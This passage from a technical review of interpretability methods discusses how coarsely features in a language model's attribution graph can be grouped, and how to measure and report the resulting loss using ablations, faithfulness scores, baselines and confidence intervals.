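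The "during" study suggests that a grouping can also be too fine. Since no feature was active on all twelve of its prompts, a graph built from single features on one prompt will lack some of the features that do the same job on the others. A "say during" group built from all twelve prompts could include those features. This is consistent with the argument about nested partitions, since a graph with all of those features as separate nodes would predict at least as well, given good enough weights, though it would be much larger. The study recorded only which features were active and tested no predictions.

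Training a smaller transcoder might give more general features, but it would also capture less of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues think a hierarchical dictionary containing both general and specific features is probably needed, and they mention "Matryoshka" sparse autoencoders as a possible step toward one. If the levels of such a dictionary were nested, a researcher could vary the coarseness of the grouping without clustering features.

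### Trading accuracy against coverage

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, measured a related trade-off between how many inputs an explanation covers and how accurate it is on them. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, then used distributed alignment search to look for intermediate steps, such as adding the first two numbers before the third. Up to layer 4 they could locate each of the three numbers separately, but by layer 11 they could locate only the full sum. In many layers in between, every hypothesis with a real intermediate step was only partly accurate.

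The causal model with a single variable holding the complete sum was perfect in every layer, but Pîslar and colleagues call it trivial because it leaves the computation a black box. Similarly, in the eight-member example, a single group predicts the target perfectly if we summarise all eight members by their weighted total instead of their plain total. A sweep therefore needs a fixed rule for summaries, or coarse groupings can look as good as fine ones.

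They solve this by using different causal models for different inputs and leaving the remaining inputs to the trivial model. The combined model's strength is the share of inputs with a non-trivial explanation, and its faithfulness is its IIA. To choose the inputs, they score every pair of inputs as 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether interchange interventions succeed in both directions, one or neither. They then add inputs greedily, starting with the best connected, as long as the average score stays above a chosen threshold.

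*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) had already looked for the largest set of inputs on which every interchange succeeds in both directions. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, because a single failed interchange disqualifies a set.

The clearest numbers come from a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluates logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. At 100% accuracy, no single causal model covered more than about half of the inputs, while one combination of models covered 75% and another covered 88%. At 80% accuracy, every model covered all the inputs.

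The 80% threshold is less demanding than it looks, because a subspace with no effect would score about 75%. Each expression joins two truth values with "and" or "or". Replacing the first value with the one from a random source input changes it half the time, and the answer changes in only half of those cases. For example, "true and false" has the same answer as "false and false".

The coverage figures may also be optimistic. The greedy method picks the inputs on which a causal model succeeds and then scores the model on those same inputs. The alignments were trained on 4,096 examples, and 64 inputs form only 64² = 4,096 ordered pairs, so many of the scored pairs had probably appeared in training.

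This experiment divides inputs rather than components into groups, so it can't show how coarse a grouped graph can be before its predictions fail. It does suggest checking whether a coarse graph's failures are concentrated on certain prompts. If they are, a researcher could use a finer graph for those prompts and keep the coarse one for the rest.

### A hierarchy without a loss curve

Other studies vary how coarse the groups are but don't measure what the graphs predict. Arora and colleagues compare groupings of 16 and 64 clusters, but only by how well they sort the attribution profiles. Patel and colleagues' text detection scores barely change as groups grow.

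Judging by its description, *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) comes closest to a true grain sweep. Its method builds a sequence of graphs, using spectral clustering to merge the nodes of each graph into the next. But the hierarchy is used to speed up the search for circuits, and the paper reports no loss for any of its levels. It plots preserved behaviour against circuit size, but for separate circuits with different numbers of nodes, so the plot doesn't compare groupings of the same components.

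The experiments the paper does report call for caution. The text says that removing the hierarchy eliminates the method's efficiency advantage, but the accompanying results give a running time of 0.3 times the full method's, which would make the version without the hierarchy more than three times as fast. The paper also reports that an exhaustive search of GPT-2 small found a 47-node circuit in four hours. Even if the original graph had only those 47 nodes, it would have 2⁴⁷ subsets, or about 140 trillion, and checking them all in four hours would require almost ten billion tests per second. Hierarchical merging may still work well, but this paper is not good evidence for how coarse a graph can be.

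### Why a general collapse point is unlikely

Nobody seems to have published a direct sweep over partitions of a language model's circuit, and no one has shown a collapse point that holds in general. There are good reasons to doubt that one exists. Small changes to the eight-member example are enough to move the collapse or remove it:

| Version of the example | Unexplained, four pairs | Unexplained, one group |
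|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 70% |
| New task: weights 4, −4, 3, −3, 1, −1, 2, −2 | 100% | 100% |
| New prompts: the last two members are never active | 0% | 17.9% |
| New prompts: all members rise and fall together | 0% | 0% |
| New intervention: one factor scales every member | 0% | 0% |

The second row has the same pairs but a different target, on which the two members of each pair have opposite effects. The pairing that lost nothing for the first task is therefore useless for the second. Similarly, a group of "Texas" features could work well as a unit for naming state capitals but poorly for questions about Texan law.

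The next two rows change only the prompts. If the prompts never activate the members with negative weights, one group predicts almost as well as two did on the original prompts. If all the members' activations rise and fall together, the plain total is enough, however much their weights differ. A sweep on fifty versions of the Dallas prompt could therefore support a much coarser graph than a sweep on varied text.

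The last row shows that a single steering factor cannot reveal differences between members, so the curve stays at zero if the arrow weights were fitted to the same prompt.

But some apparent differences between sets of prompts will be noise. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that circuits extracted using common and rare words differed in structure, but it found no reliable evidence that the underlying computations differed. Even repeated searches with words of similar frequency gave different circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds a separate circuit for each cluster of prompts. As a control, it also divides the same prompts at random into sets of matching sizes and finds circuits for those. The same control would help here, because if the collapse point varies as much between random sets as between the real ones, the difference is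 probably not due to the prompts' content.

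## How to report the behaviour a grouped graph fails to predict

A merging loss depends on the prompts and interventions used to measure it, so the researcher has to report them along with the loss. People who score ungrouped circuits have had the same problem.

### One circuit, many scores

The usual score for a circuit is its faithfulness. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's behaviour survives. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, asked how much this score depends on the details of the ablation. Their main case was the GPT-2 circuit for sentences like the one about John and Mary, which recovered 87% of the model's logit difference in the original study. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it turns scores into probabilities, and the difference here is between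 the right name and the wrong one. They kept the circuit the same and changed the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole components | Substantially higher, in one version with a median well over 100% |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not only the specified ones | Lower |
| Average the replacement activations over more prompts | Higher |
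| Use only sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

The last change is only in how the results are averaged. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt (75% and 1,000%) gives 538%. Neither figure shows that the circuit was off by about 1 on each prompt.

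On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found some scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues therefore encourage reporting the worst case as well as the average.

### What the replacement value removes

Setting a component to zero (zero ablation) removes everything it contributes. Replacing its activation with an average over similar prompts (mean ablation), or with its value on one other prompt (resample ablation), removes only what varies between those prompts. For a "state" group, zero ablation removes both the information that the prompt is about a state and the information about which state it is. Mean ablation over prompts about all fifty states removes only the information about which state it is. A grouped graph could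 therefore predict the effect of one ablation correctly and the other incorrectly.

Miller and colleagues show that the correct circuit depends on the ablation method, even in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input, so the circuit must include that edge under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. The method can also change the score when the whole model is ablated. On a task with three possible sports as answers, mean ablation gives about 33% accuracy, which is chance, while resample ablation gives 0% because the replacement activations come from an athlete who plays a different sport.

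The choice of replacement value in an ablation sometimes makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns from examples to give sums that are one too high. Ablating the attention heads responsible for the extra one reduced accuracy on this task to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value specific to each prompt.

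Later papers have mostly dealt with this problem by stating which ablation method they use or by checking a second one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation but repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, uses resample ablation for every method it compares. Results are still sensitive to the ablation method, however. When *Circuit Condensation* switched to mean ablation, two of its circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 and another scored 0.92.

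Using the same replacement values for the grouped and ungrouped graphs makes their scores comparable, but the merging loss can still depend on which values are used. Values from another prompt can reveal differences between a group's members, but zeroing the whole group or scaling it by any other single steering factor cannot.

### Scores above 100%

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) avoids some of these problems by measuring from the fully ablated model and averaging before it divides:

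faithfulness = (average score of circuit − average score of fully ablated model) / (average score of full model − average score of fully ablated model)

Suppose a circuit gets 80% right on the sports task and the full model gets 100%. With mean ablation, the faithfulness is (80 − 33) / (100 − 33), or 70%. With resample ablation, it is 80%. The formula puts both results on a scale from 0 to 1, but the same circuit still gets a different score under each ablation.

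A faithfulness score can also exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied sentences whose opening words suggest the wrong grammatical structure. For one type, its circuit had a faithfulness of 3.48, probably because the circuit left out many features that push the output the other way. A grouped graph without its inhibitory groups could score above 1 for the same reason.

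*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports values above 100% without clipping them, which keeps this evidence visible. But it calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference in performance, so a score of 348% would pass. It would be better to set an upper limit too.

### Top token, margin or KL divergence

The output measure can also hide a merging loss or exaggerate it. Suppose that, after an intervention, the network and two graphs give these invented probabilities:

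| | Sacramento | Los Angeles | Other | Top token right? | Error in margin | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 60% | 30% | 10% | – | – | – |
| Ungrouped graph | 55% | 35% | 10% | Yes | 0.24 | 0.006 |
| Grouped graph | 90% | 5% | 5% | Yes | 2.20 | 0.364 |

The margin is the logit difference between the two cities, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Merging made the prediction no worse by top token, but much worse by the other two measures. The reverse can happen when two answers are nearly tied. If the network gives them 51% and 49% and a graph predicts 49% and 51%, the top token is wrong but the KL divergence is only 0.0008.

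Real results also change with the measure. For their entity swaps, Birardi and Paulo reported both the hit rate and a logit margin, which is how far the target's logit was above that of the best other answer in the dataset. Their labelled groups came first on both measures in all four domains, but in two domains the order of the two controls depended on the measure. For paintings, the influence-matched sets had more hits than the random sets but a smaller average margin (0.16 against 1.27). The random sets could have a positive margin and almost no hits because the margin ignores words outside the dataset, and the model's actual answer could be one of those words.

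*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports KL divergence, accuracy for the top one, five and ten tokens, and the probability of the correct token. Reporting several measures is sensible for grouped graphs too, provided that the researcher chooses the headline measure before seeing the results, so that they can't pick whichever one gives the best score.

### How well the graph predicts before merging

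The arrows in a grouped graph usually come from the edges of an ungrouped one, so errors in those edges limit what the grouped graph can predict. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated individual features, a feature's influence through all paths predicted the change in the model's output better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

Ameisen and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.72 for effects on later features. This compares only the ranking of the effects, so doubling every estimate would leave it unchanged. They also ignored the sign of the effects, so the result is good evidence about which features affect which, but not about how much or in which direction.

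One layer after a disturbance, the local replacement model's response had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the network's, but the normalised squared error was still about 0.4. If the normalisation divides by the squared length of the true change, the typical error is nearly two-thirds as long as the change itself, since the square root of 0.4 is about 0.63.

The predicted direction gets gradually less accurate over later layers, and the predicted size can become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the replacement model does not rescale its activations between layers as the network does. They froze the network's attention patterns for this test, so the comparison leaves out any error from changes in attention.

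These results are especially concerning for groups that are many layers apart. They also affect how to interpret a small merging loss. If the ungrouped graph predicts 45% of the tests and random groupings predict 41%, a loss of 3 points is three quarters of the loss from grouping at random.

### DifFRACT's stage-by-stage accounts

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, give an unusually full account of what happens to a graph at each stage. They built attribution graphs for FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text and processes the two in parallel streams. Each graph explains the input to one target feature, not a whole image. They measured 86 graphs, with 51 targets in the image stream and 35 in the text stream. The medians were:

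| Stage | Image: nodes | Image: edges | Image: residual | Text: nodes | Text: edges | Text: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw graph | 10,356 | 1,442,714 | 6.5% | 4,092 | 1,302,581 | 4.2% |
| Positions merged | 900 | 272,805 | 6.5% | 1,010 | 421,750 | 4.2% |
| Pruned | 310 | 16,297 | 10.9% | 493 | 61,240 | 8.3% |

The residual is based on the conservation rule that, if nothing is missing, the edges into the target add up to its input, apart from a constant. It is the gap between that sum and the input, as a percentage of the input. On some targets, pruning even reduced the residual, because dropping edges happened to offset an earlier error.

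The middle stage merges the copies of a node at different positions in the text or image by adding up their edges. This makes the image graphs about twelve times smaller and the text graphs about four times smaller. Most of the reduction comes from merging error and input nodes, which had a separate copy at each position, rather than features.

The residual cannot detect any loss from merging a feature's edges across positions, because regrouping the terms of a sum leaves the total unchanged. Suppose a feature adds 5 to the target's input at one position and subtracts 4 at another, so the merged edge has a weight of 1. Suppressing the feature at the first position alone lowers the target's input by 5, which the merged edge cannot predict. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that summing can hide cancellations like this. In their own interventions, they scale a feature by the same factor at every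 position, so the merged edge is enough to predict the feature's direct effect on the target.

They also tested predictions about the original model. For each graph, they ablated 30 influential features one at a time and compared the effects on the other 29 with the graph's estimates. The average Spearman correlation was 0.68 for image targets, ranging from 0.35 to 0.90, and 0.55 for text targets, ranging from 0.32 to 0.73. But they ran this test on the graphs before merging positions or pruning, so the results apply only to the first row of the table. Repeating the test for the later rows would have measured how much predictive accuracy was lost at each step.

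Whether the text graphs or the image graphs rank higher also depends on the measure. Features account for an average of 84% of the target's input in the text graphs but only 46% in the image graphs, so the text graphs are much better by this measure. They are worse by Spearman correlation, and the two are close by Pearson correlation (0.74 for text and 0.77 for image), which the largest effects dominate.

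Normalisation also affects how residuals compare across models. For a related model, FLUX.1[dev], the median residual before pruning was slightly smaller in absolute terms than the one above (2.55 against 3.10), but much larger as a percentage (20.3% against 6.5%), because the targets' inputs were only about a quarter as large.

Mazur and colleagues also report more than one outcome for their interventions. The model tends to paint objects like a "white stop sign" red, and they tried to correct this by suppressing four features. One way of choosing the features left only 0.8% of the objects red, the lowest share of any method, but it destroyed the object in 75.8% of the images. Choosing three of the four from the attribution graph left 4.2% red and destroyed the object in 13.8% of the images.

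### A constructed report

Suppose a researcher has grouped the features for state capitals and runs 1,000 interchange interventions on held-out prompts. A test counts as a success if the graph predicts the network's top token:

| Graph | Tests predicted correctly | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 88% | – |
| Pruned, each feature its own node | 81% | −7 points |
| Pruned and grouped | 69% | −12 points |
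| Pruned, random groupings of equal sizes | 41% | −28 points |

The merging loss is 81 − 69 = 12 points. Comparing the grouped graph with the unpruned one would give 19 points, which wrongly attributes the 7 points lost in pruning to merging. The unpruned graph failed on 12% of the tests.

The random groupings show how much of the accuracy depends on which features go together. The researcher shuffles the features among groups of the same sizes, recomputes the arrows by the same rule, and averages the accuracy over many shuffles, which gives a baseline of 41%. The pruned graph leads this baseline by 81 − 41 = 40 points before merging and by 69 − 41 = 28 points after, so the grouping keeps 28/40 = 70% of the lead. This percentage depends on the baseline. If the random groupings had scored 51%, the same 12-point loss would have left only 60% of the lead.

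The spread of the random scores is also worth reporting, but a circuit's rank among them is not very informative on its own. All 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* beat all 100 random sets of edges of the same size, so rank cannot distinguish the better circuits from the worse ones.

For an interval around the 12 points, the researcher needs to know how often the two graphs succeed on the same tests:

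| | Grouped graph right | Grouped graph wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrouped graph right | 660 | 150 | 810 |
| Ungrouped graph wrong | 30 | 160 | 190 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

Merging broke 150 predictions and repaired 30. Only these 180 tests affect the difference between the graphs, and the standard error of a paired difference is

SE = √( [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n )

where b is the number of broken predictions, c is the number of repaired ones and n is the number of tests. Here this is √((0.18 − 0.0144)/1,000) ≈ 0.0129. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the merging loss is 12 ± 2.5 points.

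Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate samples would have given a margin of 3.8 points. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some tests being hard or easy for both graphs, because a test on which both succeed or both fail adds nothing to the difference. It also shows the 30 repaired predictions, which can't be seen from the totals alone.

The 70% needs an interval too. If we treat the random baseline as exactly 41%, a standard approximation gives about 64% to 76%.

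These intervals assume the tests are independent. If the 1,000 tests consist of 20 on each of 50 base prompts, results on the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If their correlation is 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the margin for the merging loss grows from 2.5 to 4.3 points. The researcher can account for this correlation by resampling whole prompts instead of individual tests.

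The average still does not show where the graph fails. Suppose 200 of the tests patch each of five groups:

| Group patched | Ungrouped graph | Grouped graph | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 86% | 82% | 4 points |
| State | 84% | 44% | 40 points |
| "Capital" relation | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| Say a capital | 76% | 71% | 5 points |
| Say the answer | 79% | 74% | 5 points |

The "state" group causes two-thirds of the total loss, so splitting it, perhaps into early and late features, would be better than making the whole graph finer. A reader who saw only the 69% average might reasonably trust the "state" group, which is the main point of the diagram.

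### What to include

The three views of groups disagree about how much of this a report needs:

| Item | What to state | Views that could call it optional |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | The members of every group, and how the tests treat ungrouped components | None |
| Group summary | How members' activations become one value, and how arrows get their weights | Reading aid, joint movement |
| Intervention set | Prompts, replacement values, token positions and output measure | Reading aid |
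| Steering factors | Every factor tried, and the rule for choosing one | Reading aid, causal abstraction |
| Average result | Accuracy, with an interval | None |
| Worst result | The prompts and interventions with the largest errors | Reading aid, joint movement |
| Failures by group | Accuracy on the tests that change each group | None |
| Ungrouped baseline | Accuracy with each kept component as its own node | Joint movement, causal abstraction |
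| Random baseline | Accuracy of random groupings of equal sizes, with their spread | Reading aid, causal abstraction |

Someone who uses groups as reading aids can leave out the interventions if they test whether people can predict the model's answers to new prompts. The test must include the ungrouped baseline to show whether grouping helps people make those predictions.

If a group's members should move together, the steering factors are the most important thing to report. Birardi and Paulo report that the winning factors clustered near 2.4 and 6.9, far below their default of 20, so reporting only the default would mislead readers about the search. A numerical summary of the group is less important, since a single factor scales all its members alike. The random baseline is necessary because a large enough disturbance can change the answer whichever features it affects.

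Defenders of causal abstraction can omit steering factors, because interchange interventions don't use any. They can also reasonably argue that an exact abstraction needs neither the ungrouped baseline nor the random-grouping one, since it is judged against the network rather than another graph. But for an approximate abstraction, an accuracy of 69% is hard to interpret without knowing that the ungrouped graph reaches 81% and random groupings reach 41%. Anyone who reports a merging loss needs the ungrouped baseline.
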